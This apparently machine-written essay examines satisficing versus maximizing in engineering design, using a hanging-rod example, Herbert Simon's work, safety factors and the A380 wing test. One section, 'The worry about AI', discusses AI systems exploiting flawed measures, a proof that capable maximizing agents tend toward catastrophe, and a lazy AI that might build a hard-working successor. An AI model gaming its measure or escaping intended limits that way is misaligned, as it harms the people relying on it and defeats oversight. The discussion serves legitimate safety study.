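# Satisficing and safety margins in engineering design practice

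## The parts of a design problem and the question about AI

Engineering design means deciding the shape, size and material of a thing before anyone builds it. Most of it starts from requirements. A bridge has to carry its traffic, and a chair has to hold a heavy person. Designers try to meet these requirements with a safety margin, a deliberate gap between what a thing can bear and what they expect it to bear. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon held that designers look for a solution that is good enough and stop when they find one, which he called satisficing. The alternative is maximizing, or optimizing, which means choosing the available option that scores highest on some measure. Whether engineers satisfice or maximize also matters to some researchers who fear that powerful AI systems will do harm by maximizing, and who want to know whether milder methods can solve hard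 problems.

### A rod and a load

A workshop wants to hang a machine from a roof beam by a single steel rod. The machine weighs 10 kilonewtons (kN), about as much as a small car. Failure here means that the steel starts to stretch permanently, which happens at a stress of 250 newtons per square millimetre, an ordinary value for structural steel. The rod's strength in newtons is therefore 250 times its cross-sectional area in square millimetres. To carry 10,000 newtons, it needs an area of at least 40 square millimetres, which makes a round rod a little over 7 millimetres across.

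The cross-section is the design variable, which the designer is free to choose. The requirement that strength at least equal load is a constraint, a condition the design must meet but gains nothing by exceeding. The amount of steel is the objective, the quantity the designer tries to minimise or, in other problems, maximise. A feasible design is one that meets every constraint. Suppose the rod also has to pass through a hole 20 millimetres wide in the beam. Feasible rods then have cross-sections from 40 to about 314 square millimetres. With a 6-millimetre hole, no rod would be feasible, and the workshop would have to drill a wider hole or buy stronger steel.

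Writing A for the area, the whole problem fits on one line:

$$\text{minimize } A \quad \text{subject to} \quad 250A \ge 10{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad A \le 314$$

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) puts problems with hundreds of variables into the same form, with one function to minimize and a list of constraints to satisfy. For the lightest rod, the strength constraint is active, meaning the design is exactly at the limit. The hole constraint is inactive, so the workshop could delete it without changing the answer.

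Deciding which quantity is the objective and which is a constraint takes judgement. The textbook recommends minimizing weight or cost and putting a limit on stress among the constraints. Stress is what breaks a structure, but minimizing it would lead to the thickest rod that fits through the hole, because the stress in the rod is the load divided by the area and keeps falling as steel is added. Minimizing the amount of steel without requiring any strength would lead to no rod at all.

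A specification lists the requirements a finished design must meet to be accepted. A specification for the rod would require a strength of 10 kN and a fit through the hole, so an inspector would pass a rod of 45 square millimetres or one of 300. Commercial contracts often work the same way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), a paper on holding AI agents responsible for what they do, notes that service agreements commonly set a minimum level of performance rather than the best the provider could manage. Its example is a taxi driver who quotes 20 to 30 minutes for a trip to the airport. A passenger who gets there in 25 has no grounds for complaint, even if 20 was possible.

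### Two ways to put the task

The workshop can ask for a rod that holds, or for the lightest rod that holds. Suppose the storeroom has round rods of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres. Someone given the first request might pick the 12 mm rod, calculate that it will carry 28 kN, and stop there, without learning that the 8 mm rod would also hold. Someone given the second request has to compare rods. If a supplier will make rods of any thickness, the lightest one that holds has a cross-section of exactly 40 square millimetres.

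*Engineering Design Optimization* draws the same contrast between whole design processes. In conventional design, engineers analyse a design and judge whether it is good enough. If it isn't, they use intuition and experience to change it, then analyse it again. In design optimization, an algorithm makes the changes and stops only when no design "close by" is better. For most complicated problems, nobody can prove that the algorithm has found the best design overall, and engineers are often satisfied with one that is better than similar designs and the one they started with. Much of what is called optimization therefore does not strictly maximize.

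If the load is exactly 10 kN and the steel fails at exactly 250 newtons per square millimetre, the second request is better, because both rods carry the load and the 12-millimetre rod contains almost three times as much steel as the lightest.

Real loads and steel strengths vary. The machine weighs more when its tank is full and jerks when it starts, and one batch of steel differs from the next. Suppose the load averages 10 kN with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 kN, and the steel's strength averages 250 MPa with a standard deviation of 20 MPa. If load and strength vary independently along bell curves, the lightest rod fails half the time, because its average strength equals the average load. The 8-millimetre rod fails about 3.5% of the time, and the 12-millimetre rod practically never fails.

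The lightest rod does so badly because reducing its cross-section always improves the score, so the search stops only at the constraint, which marks the edge of failure. A request for any rod that holds doesn't push the choice towards that edge, but it doesn't guarantee a margin either. The first person got their margin by luck. If a 7.2-millimetre rod had been at the front of the shelf, they would have accepted it, and it is nearly as bad as the lightest.

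*Design Under Uncertainty*, a tutorial for Sandia National Laboratories' PyApprox software library, describes a beam that behaves much like the rod. The beam sticks out from a wall with two uncertain loads at its free end, and the program looks for the smallest cross-section that keeps stress and sag within limits. When every load and material property has its nominal value, the optimal design is exactly at those limits. The program then tests that design with 10,000 random combinations of loads and properties, and a significant share of them exceed the limits. Requiring a margin of three standard deviations makes failures far rarer and the beam only modestly larger.

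In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026) studied an industrial problem involving a pair of telecommunication satellites that share one rocket. They maximized the working life of the first satellite, subject to limits that included the time it takes to climb to its final orbit and the propellant it uses. The best design lasted 20.43 years and sat exactly at both of those limits. When they let 18 inputs vary, including the efficiency of the thrusters and the accuracy of the fuel gauge, the design violated each of the two limits about 50% of the time. They then maximized the working life again, this time requiring the probability of violating any limit to be very small. This shortened the life by about four months and reduced the highest of the probabilities to 0.26%.

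Sapin and colleagues were still maximizing when they got the safer design, so their result doesn't show that designers should stop maximizing and only meet constraints. They also tried the usual remedy, a generic margin on the two active limits, but it shortened the satellite's life by eight months more for the same reliability. The workshop could follow their example by asking for the lightest rod that holds with a safety factor, a required ratio of strength to load. A factor of 1.5 would give a cross-section of 60 square millimetres.

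But somebody has to think of an uncertainty before it can go into the constraint. The problem may not include rust, or a later owner who hangs a second machine below the first. The search then leaves no extra steel for them, because it removes any steel the problem doesn't require. The 12-millimetre rod would carry both machines, though nobody chose it for that reason.

### The worry about AI

Developers commonly train AI systems to score well on some measure, such as tests passed or answers that human raters prefer. The measure never captures everything the developers want, and optimizers find such gaps even in ordinary engineering software. *Engineering Design Optimization* warns that a program minimizing weight will discover that negative thickness gives negative weight if nobody sets a lower bound on thickness. That is harmless, because an engineer who reads the result will see that it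 is absurd. The worry is about systems that can act on their answers, in a world that offers far more ways to score well than anyone has listed, some of them terrible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this worry a mathematical form. The paper acknowledges that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed measure have been benign. But it proves that under certain conditions an agent that maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes tends towards catastrophe once it is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because serious damage takes competence. An AI that edited a power grid's software at random, for example, would hardly get a change past review. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's capability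 by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and gives valuable results. How well the conditions fit real systems is open to argument, since the agent in the proof knows its environment and truly maximizes, which no trained system does perfectly.

One proposal is to build AI systems that stop sooner. LessWrong's reference page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and stops. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to end in human extinction, doubt that such restraint would last in a system capable enough to be useful. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that training could produce an AI that acts lazy, but that the laziness would disappear by the time developers had made the system capable enough to cure cancer.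 They think that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and stopping. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also by them, adds that a lazy AI might find building a hard-working AI as easy as any other way to get the job done. The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that it is hard to search safely for a plan powerful enough to solve a hard problem, even if the AI only writes the plan down and people carry it out. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that nobody has to build an AI whose long-term goals would stay safe under extreme optimization, and that the danger is smaller at intermediate levels of capability.

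Engineering looks like a counterexample to the claim that hard problems require maximizing. An airliner is hard to design, yet its designers work to specifications and regulations that state what is good enough. Nobody has to show that a bridge is the best possible one before it opens. If engineers can solve hard problems by stopping at good enough, perhaps an AI could as well. Some computer scientists already want to think of AI agents this way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes Simon's account as a foundation, on the ground that artificial agents, like people, have limited information, computing power and time. *Designing for Accountable Agents* suggests judging an agent's performance by whether it was good enough.

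The rod is a reason to look more closely at the counterexample before accepting it. A rod that meets its specification may come from a search that stopped at the first success or from one that kept cutting until it reached a constraint, and the inspector's paperwork is the same in both cases. That leaves open whether engineers succeed by meeting constraints and then stopping, or whether much of their success depends on maximizing that the specification doesn't show. It is also an open question whether an AI that solves hard problems could work the way engineers do, and whether it would be any safer if it did.

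## What satisficing means

Somebody who takes the 12-millimetre rod because it will carry the machine, and looks no further, is satisficing. Simon developed the idea for economics before he applied it to design. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows all the available options, can rank every outcome and can compute which option is best. He saw no evidence that people make such computations in any choice of real complexity.

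### The 1955 model

Simon began by simplifying the scale of value so that a chooser scores each outcome as either 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). A man selling his house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, the standard an option has to meet before he accepts it.

A scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 the same if both are satisfactory, even though a seller would prefer the second. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next one comes, so he may never get to choose between the two. He added that each extra dollar may matter less than the one before, in which case the two-value scale can be a fair approximation.

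The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. Chess players do something like this in the middle game. They look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and don't try to establish which move is best. Simon tried the procedure on two positions. The game could legally continue in about 10<sup>24</sup> ways over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, and he had to examine fewer than 100 of them.

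Hardly any structure would pass the test of "every possible outcome" if those outcomes included every conceivable load. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* also lists two looser tests. One requires only that the average payoff reach the aspiration level. The other requires the probability of falling short to stay below a small limit, which is close to what Sapin and colleagues required for their satellites.

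People often examine options one after another, and Simon proposed that they take the first satisfactory one. Two people with the same standard can therefore choose different rods from the same storeroom if they examine them in a different order.

A chooser's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this principle vague, but it helps the model by ensuring that some option will eventually be satisfactory and by narrowing the choice when too many are. A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep the standard and look for more options. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to restrict themselves to the listed options and tried to invent safer ones. In Simon's terms,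 the more persistent a chooser is, the more they adjust the range of options rather than the standard.

He also connected the model to linear programming, a method for optimizing when the objective and all the constraints are linear. In linear programming, checking whether a plan is feasible is a separate computation from finding the best feasible plan. If the planner asks only that the payoff exceed some amount, the payoff becomes one more constraint, and the task becomes a feasibility check. For example, instead of looking for the lightest rod that holds, the workshop could look for a rod that holds and weighs less than a kilogram per metre. Three of the five rods in the storeroom pass that test, and the workshop can use any of them.

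### Optimizing a simplified world

Designers who satisfice can still use optimization software. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find a satisfactory solution in a fairly realistic model of the world or an optimal solution in a simplified one.

His example of the second came from work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on factories that face fluctuating orders. Such a factory can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold stock, but finding the best balance usually takes far too much computation. The four assumed that every cost is quadratic, which means roughly that it grows with the square of the distance from some ideal level. The best production rule is then a simple linear formula, and the only information it requires about future sales is their expected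 value. The formula is optimal for an imaginary factory with quadratic costs, but its result for the real factory is at best satisfactory.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) described a trade-off between optimizing methods and heuristic search. The optimizing methods of operations research, the mathematical study of management decisions, require the user to fit the problem into a form the methods can handle. Heuristic search, which explores options selectively by rules of thumb, can use a messier and more detailed model but generally doesn't find the optimum. Simon thought each approach was sometimes preferable.

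On this account, an engineer who runs an optimizer on a computer model and accepts the answer because it is good enough for the real structure is satisficing. The engineer maximizes within the model but satisfices in deciding to accept the model and its answer. Two people can disagree about whether engineers satisfice if one is thinking of the model and the other of the building. Simon warned in 1955 that people need to say which level of a decision they are discussing.

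He reported from experience that the optimum of a simplified model will often be satisfactory in reality. Whether it is must depend on what the model leaves out. If the factory's true costs differ a little from the quadratic ones, the plan will probably be a little too expensive. But the lightest rod from the workshop, which is also the optimum of a simplified model, fails half the time in reality.

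### Search costs and constraints

People often explain satisficing in terms that better fit maximizing. The blog post *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), for example, describes satisficing as taking the cost of further information into account. That is closer to a theory that the economist George Stigler published in 1961. Stigler's example is a used-car buyer who keeps searching until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. This is maximizing with the cost of search included.

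Optimizing under constraints also differs from satisficing. Simon's example was finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The nutritional limits define what is enough, as an aspiration level does, but the search continues until it finds the lowest price.

A small example shows all three. A design office needs a bracket, and every draft it produces will hold the load. The production cost varies from draft to draft and is equally likely to be any amount between €1,000 and €2,000. Each draft costs €20 in working time.

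An engineer who counts the cost of searching asks whether one more draft is worth €20. Suppose the cheapest so far costs x euros. The chance that the next one is cheaper is (x − 1000)/1000, and if it is, it saves (x − 1000)/2 on average. The engineer should stop when the product of the two has fallen to €20:

$$\frac{(x-1000)^2}{2000} = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 1200$$

So the cost-counting engineer stops at the first draft that costs €1,200 or less. A satisficing engineer sets a budget of €1,500 and stops at the first draft within it. A third engineer has time for exactly ten drafts and must find the cheapest, which is a constrained optimization. Suppose the drafts come out, in order, at €1,720, €1,430, €1,610, €1,260, €1,150, €1,380, €1,080, €1,300, €1,810 and €1,290.

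| Engineer | Drafts made | Bracket chosen | Total with drafting | Average total over many such projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing at €1,500 | 2 | €1,430 | €1,470 | €1,290 |
| Counting search costs | 5 | €1,150 | €1,250 | €1,200 |
| Cheapest of ten | 10 | €1,080 | €1,280 | €1,291 |

Here the satisficer loses €90 on average by stopping so soon. But calculating the €1,200 figure requires knowing the range of possible costs before the search begins. Suppose the bracket is harder to make than anyone thought, and drafts actually come out between €1,300 and €2,300. An engineer waiting for €1,200 will never stop unless something prompts a new estimate. The satisficer finds an acceptable bracket after five drafts on average, and €1,500 now happens to be exactly the best place to stop, though the satisficer could not have known that.

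Simon made the same point about his house seller. In an appendix he derived the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and acting optimally on the remaining days. The seller can compute it by working backwards from a last day on which a sale is certain, but this requires almost complete information about the offers likely to arrive on every later day. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, until one is good enough. In the main text Simon granted that it would make sense to speak of an optimal amount of persistence if people could measure payoffs and search costs on one scale, but he argued that they generally can't.

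The two approaches also respond differently when searching gets cheaper. If new software cuts the price of a draft to €5, the cost-counting engineer's limit drops at once from €1,200 to €1,100. The satisficer's limit stays at €1,500 until a run of easy successes leads them to lower it. Simon conceded in his Nobel lecture that, in long-run equilibrium, choosing with adjustable aspiration levels might amount to optimal choice with search costs included. Even then, his satisficer doesn't estimate the costs and returns of searching.

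### Indifference and inability

One simple way to picture a satisficer is as someone who doesn't care how far an option exceeds the threshold, and so assigns a value of 0 to every rod that fails and 1 to every rod that holds. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) formalizes aspiration levels in roughly this way, as a value scale with a single step or something close to one, and connects it to maximizing expected utility. With an exact step, an option's expected utility is the probability that it clears the threshold.

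Maximizing the probability of success is different from satisficing. Someone who wants the highest possible chance of success will turn down the 12-millimetre rod, which practically never fails, for the 16-millimetre one, which fails even less often. If the supplier offers a 20-millimetre rod that still fits through the hole, they will want that. A satisficer also sets a standard for the probability, perhaps one failure in a thousand, and takes the first rod that meets it. This distinction matters for AI agents built to satisfice, since an agent whose only goal is to reach a threshold may still put great effort into making sure it does.

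Nor does a satisficer have to be indifferent. The house seller would take $25,000 over $16,000 if both buyers stood at the door.

Satisficing is also confused with simply being unable to do better, and Simon's own wording adds to the confusion. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* he wrote that people accept good enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". The book's chapter on the science of design uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 15 cities there are about 44 billion possible trips, and the number grows very quickly as cities are added, so a salesman with many cities to visit has to be content with a reasonably short route. Designers also have to generate their own options, and can never be sure that they have thought of them all.

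People often satisfice because they can't find the best option, but satisficing is different from being unable to find it. A program searching for the shortest route may run out of time and return the best one it has found, but it would have kept looking if given another hour. A satisficer who wants any route under 500 kilometres stops on finding one, even if there is time left. People also satisfice when the best option is easy to find. For example, an engineer might take the first adequate rod in the storeroom, even though comparing all five would take about a minute.

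The main reason Simon gave for satisficing is that people can't find the optimum. He expected that as computers grew more powerful, decision theorists would change their advice and businesses would change their practice in turn. He noted that American firms appeared to hold significantly smaller inventories once they had formal methods for calculating when to reorder and how much. If people stop searching early only because they can't find the optimum, they have less reason to stop early once they can. Anyone who values satisficing as a form of restraint, in an engineer or in an AI system, needs another reason for it.

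### Several goals with no common scale

Simon's doubts about maximizing went back to a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. They couldn't use the textbook economic method of shifting funds until the last dollar brought the same return on either side, because nobody could measure the returns. One administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where adults guided children's play.

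When a choice involves several goals, the 1955 model gives each goal its own aspiration level. A job, for example, is satisfactory if its salary, climate and prestige all meet their levels, so the person choosing doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon wrote that if no option meets every level, the search continues while one or more of the levels gradually fall, but he didn't say which should fall first.

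The German economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory, at first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) restate it compactly in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*. Each goal has an ordered set of possible levels, and the chooser currently aspires to one level for each goal. The urgency order ranks the goals by how much the chooser wants to raise their levels. The retreat variable is the goal whose level the chooser will lower if no option meets all the current aspirations.

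Suppose a firm is designing a folding chair that should hold 120 kg, weigh no more than 4 kg and cost no more than €40. Strength is the most urgent goal, followed by price. Weight is the retreat variable, the goal the designers relax if no chair meets all three levels. They find no such chair, so they raise the weight limit to 4.5 kg, and now one passes. They then check whether some chair could hold 130 kg within the same limits on weight and price. If one can, they raise the strength level. If not, they try to improve the next most urgent goal. They stop when they can't improve any level without relaxing another.

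They never state how many euros a kilogram is worth. Accepting half a kilogram of extra weight to keep the other two levels arguably reveals a price, but only for that one concession at that point in the search. The urgency order and the retreat variable can both change as the levels change, so the concessions need not follow a fixed rate of exchange.

Hegelich and colleagues use the theory in a small AI model that approves or rejects the actions of software agents. They add a floor for each goal, below which the aspiration level can't be lowered. If every available option falls below at least one floor, the model rejects them all. This separates aspiration levels, which can be lowered when the search is hard, from constraints, which can't, though both look like "good enough". After a discouraging month, the chair firm may accept a heavier chair, but if a safety standard requires the chair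 to hold 110 kg, the firm still may not sell one that holds 100 kg. A written specification may list both kinds of requirement without marking which is which.

### Whether every satisficer maximizes something

Some people argue that satisficing is only maximizing under another name, and at one level they are right. A workshop hand might always look along the shelf from left to right and take the first rod that holds. Say the usable rods lie in the order 12, 8, 16 and 10 millimetres. If any are removed, the hand takes the leftmost one that remains. A maximizer who preferred the rods in that order would make exactly the same choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can write down a utility function that fits them perfectly.

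But the function only describes how the rods are arranged on the shelf. If somebody rearranges them overnight, the hand's apparent preferences will be different in the morning, though the hand has not changed. To predict the new choices, the observer has to know the standard and the order of search, which the satisficing account already supplied. If the standard also changes with experience, the hand may refuse a rod on Friday that was acceptable on Monday, and no fixed ranking of the rods will fit both choices.

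Satisficing can also resemble optimizing. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. It stays with an option whose average result meets its aspiration level, and when none does, it tends to try the options it has neglected. If the level lies between the success rates of the best and second-best options, only the best one passes, and satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing. If the level is higher than any option can reach, the agent never settles on one, and an observer could easily mistake it for a maximizer. A high enough standard therefore removes most of the practical difference between the two. Engineers asked for a bridge lighter than any yet built may search as relentlessly as engineers asked for the lightest bridge possible.

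A more substantial version of the objection is that people do maximize once the effort of thinking is counted. Simon replied that this makes the problem harder, because someone who already can't work out the best option must also estimate how much effort additional search would take and how much it would improve the result.

Milton Friedman defended economic theory by arguing that an unrealistic assumption does no harm so long as the predictions are good enough. Simon observed that economists who insist that businessmen maximize are themselves satisficing when they judge their theories this way. He also argued that the usual evidence can't settle whether people maximize. People generally buy less of a thing when its price goes up, which is consistent with maximizing. But Gary Becker, an economist on the maximizing side, had shown that many other decision rules, including quite irrational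 ones, lead to the same pattern, because a higher price changes what people can afford. Simon thought researchers should watch people decide, step by step, and pointed out that they had the methods to do it. For designers, this means watching what they do after the first draft that passes.

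## Safety factors and what they protect against

A draft design can pass only if someone has already decided how strong it must be. For structures, engineers usually express that decision as a safety factor. The term can mean either the required factor, which a rule or a client sets, or the achieved factor, which is the ratio of a particular design's strength to its load. If the workshop requires a factor of 1.5 for its 10 kN machine, the rod has to carry at least 15 kN. The 12-millimetre rod carries about 28 kN, so its achieved factor is about 2.8.

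Aerospace engineers combine the two numbers into what they call the margin of safety, which counts only the strength beyond the requirement:

$$\text{margin of safety} = \frac{\text{achieved factor}}{\text{required factor}} - 1$$

| Rod | Strength | Achieved factor | Margin of safety if the rule is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 7.1 kN | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| 8 mm | 12.6 kN | 1.26 | −0.16 |
| 10 mm | 19.6 kN | 1.96 | +0.31 |
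| 12 mm | 28.3 kN | 2.83 | +0.88 |
| 16 mm | 50.3 kN | 5.03 | +2.35 |

The 8-millimetre rod has a negative margin of safety, although it could carry a quarter more than the machine's weight. A rod with a cross-section of exactly 60 square millimetres would have a margin of zero and would pass. So when an aerospace engineer reports a zero margin, the structure still has the full required safety factor.

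### What the extra strength is for

Wilbur Wright told his father in 1900 that he was building his flying machine to bear about five times his own weight, according to *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history of US Air Force practice. Numerical safety factors were fairly new at the time. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an engineering manual of 1858, according to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006).

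According to Hansson's summary of standard accounts of structural engineering, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. For the rod, these might be a full tank, a poor batch of steel, a formula that assumes a straight pull when the rod hangs at an angle and bends, a previously unknown kind of cracking, and a designer who misreads the machine's weight.

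Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three NASA engineers, reject most of that list in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. In their view, the aircraft factor covers only accidental loads above the largest one expected in service, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within the drawing's tolerance. They say it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variation in the material or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes. If the extra strength saves a badly made part, they call that "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

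Much of the disagreement comes from the other safeguards that aerospace has. Aircraft engineers base their calculations on a strength that tests have shown nearly all samples of an alloy to exceed, rather than on the average. Inspectors look for misdrilled holes, and full-size tests check the analysis, so the safety factor has to deal mainly with loads. A workshop with one rod and no test programme needs its factor to cover everything on the longer list.

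The longer list makes sense because extra strength physically helps against an overload, a weak batch or a miscalculation. Zipay and colleagues, however, are concerned with what an engineer may count on, and several people can easily count on the same reserve. Suppose the workshop's rod has a factor of 1.5. The buyer accepts steel that is 15% weaker than specified, the analyst uses a formula that overlooks a 10% loss of strength, and the machine arrives 20% heavier than planned. Any one of these would be harmless, but together they leave a rod with a strength of 11.5 kN holding up 12 kN.

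The short list is doubtful as history, though. Muller and Schmid quote a report from the early 1930s that describes a 50 percent margin as an allowance for imperfect material, approximate analysis and poor knowledge of the loads. When a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering the factor in 1939, colleagues defended it by citing fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in thickness. Zipay and colleagues describe how a modern aerospace engineer should treat the factor, but earlier engineers expected it to cover more.

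### Where 1.5 came from

In the 1920s, American military aircraft had no official safety factor. Specifications gave a breaking load as a multiple of the aircraft's weight (in g), and engineers assumed that pilots would ordinarily reach about half of it. Muller and Schmid call this supposed factor of 2.0 more of an opinion, based on limited flight data. No rule limited pilots to that load. In 1924, James Doolittle reached 7.8 g in a sharp pull-up in an aircraft designed to break at 8.5 g, so the actual factor was about 1.09. The Army later raised the design value for such aircraft to 12 g, and by 1930 test pilots were reaching 9 g.

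During test flights in 1930, the loads measured on the tail were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report on the flights assumed that the safety factor should be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed 1.5 and found that the measurements agreed with it.

The Air Corps adopted the second view, applying a factor of 1.5 to tail loads in 1930 and to aircraft structures generally in March 1934. Epstein, an Air Corps engineer who wrote one of the main specifications, recalled that aircraft were already flying at two-thirds or more of their breaking load without incident. Shanley, an engineer at the civil aviation authority, favoured 1.5 over 2.0 because it let pilots use more of the strength their aircraft already had. Nobody could justify the number statistically at the time, as Modlin and Zipay (2014) note in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for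 Aircraft & Spacecraft*.

The Air Corps adopted the factor of 1.5 for tails before the 1930s aluminium alloy that is popularly thought to explain it came into use. That alloy broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to stretch permanently, but the ratio for the older alloy was about 1.7. The people who made the rule were satisficing, because they accepted a number that seemed to work.

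American and European aircraft rules still use a safety factor of 1.5. Limit load is the largest load expected in service, and ultimate load is limit load multiplied by the factor. The European rules require a structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing (quoted in Harris, 2019, *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity*).

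Aircraft occasionally need the margin above their design limit. Zipay and colleagues list airliners that broke up in flight and others that survived. A Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in 1966 when it met turbulence with gusts far above the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 9 kilometres in under two and a half minutes but landed safely. The people on board felt as much as 5 g, twice the usual limit for a large airliner at full weight, although the 747 had burned much of its fuel by then, which reduced the load on its wings.

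### Spacecraft and the price in weight

The usual safety factor for spacecraft is 1.4. It comes from an Air Force study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned crewed spaceplane. To save weight, the engineers allowed stresses closer to the point at which the metal stretches permanently. They used a factor of 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against permanent stretching, and intended this combination only for that booster. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 factor without the 1.1 factor.

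In 1996 NASA issued a common standard for safety factors, after its centres had used different ones for similar hardware. The standard's numbers were the consensus judgment of a group of structural engineers. They agreed on a minimum of 1.4 for metal structures, whether or not the vehicle carried a crew, because a lower factor would have saved little weight for the added risk. NASA also made overloads less likely, for example by updating the flight software on launch day to control the loads during ascent.

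Lowering the safety factor reduces structural weight less than proportionally. Zipay and colleagues use a formula in which structural weight grows with the factor raised to the power 0.604. Under this formula, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1.25 saves about 10.5%. The formula comes from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, so it is only a rough guide to newer ones.

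The same two changes would remove about 7% and 17% of the hanging rod's steel, because every part of the rod carries the load. Much of an aircraft's structure serves other purposes. Muller and Schmid describe a fighter wing that weighs about 1,800 pounds (roughly 820 kilograms) when installed. The skins that provide most of its bending strength make up only about 40% of that weight, and a lower safety factor would hardly reduce the weight of the flaps, actuators and seals.

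Zipay and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to estimate how much a lower safety factor reduces safety. They assume that loads follow a bell curve and that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes a breaking load about four times as likely. They think there are better ways to save weight, such as tightening manufacturing tolerances and removing arbitrary extra allowances from the loads.

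### The A380 wing

On 14 February 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse tested whether the wings of the A380, the world's largest airliner, could bear 1.5 times limit load. The test airframe had already carried limit load. Before the load reached the target, both wings cracked simultaneously between the engines, with the tips more than 24 feet (7 metres) above their normal position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006).

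Accounts differ slightly on the load at which the A380 wing broke. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* gives 145% of limit load, while *Validation Pyramid and the failure of the A-380 wing* (Babuška, Nobile and Tempone, 2007) gives 147%. Aviation Week's *Other News* (2006) places the break between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load, which fits both. The achieved factor was therefore about 1.45 to 1.47, and the margin of safety was −0.03 to −0.02.

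Airbus had predicted the strength of the wing with a computer model. Engineers check such models against a pyramid of tests, with small samples of material at the bottom and increasingly large parts of the aircraft above them. Babuška and colleagues blame a missing experiment in the pyramid, which they say would have revealed the problem. AIN suggested that earlier weight-saving may have left no margin for error in the test. The two explanations are compatible, since a small error in the model matters much more when the design has no spare strength.

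Airbus never repeated the test on a second pair of wings. FlightGlobal reported that Noël Forgeard, joint chief executive of Airbus's parent company, told reporters the following month that the company had enough evidence that the wing was good. After analysing the results, engineers designed reinforcing strips for some of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing. The strips and their bolts added 30 kilograms to each aircraft already built, according to a trade report reposted on a pilots' forum as *A380 modification because of the test results*. For later aircraft, Airbus planned to build the extra strength into the parts.

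Kingsley-Jones reported that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined the findings and approved the approach, with formal approval of the changes to follow in the certification documents. EASA certified the aircraft on 12 December 2006, after more than 800 meetings and a review of more than 1,500 documents, according to AIN (2007).

Certification did not require a second test because a manufacturer may prove strength by analysis if tests support it. Under the guidance that Harris quotes, engineers should investigate any mismatch between analysis and tests and adjust their models. A broken wing is good evidence for this because it shows where the structure fails and at what load. Still, the claim that the strengthened wing reaches 1.5 rests on calculation by a company whose earlier calculation was 2 or 3% too high.

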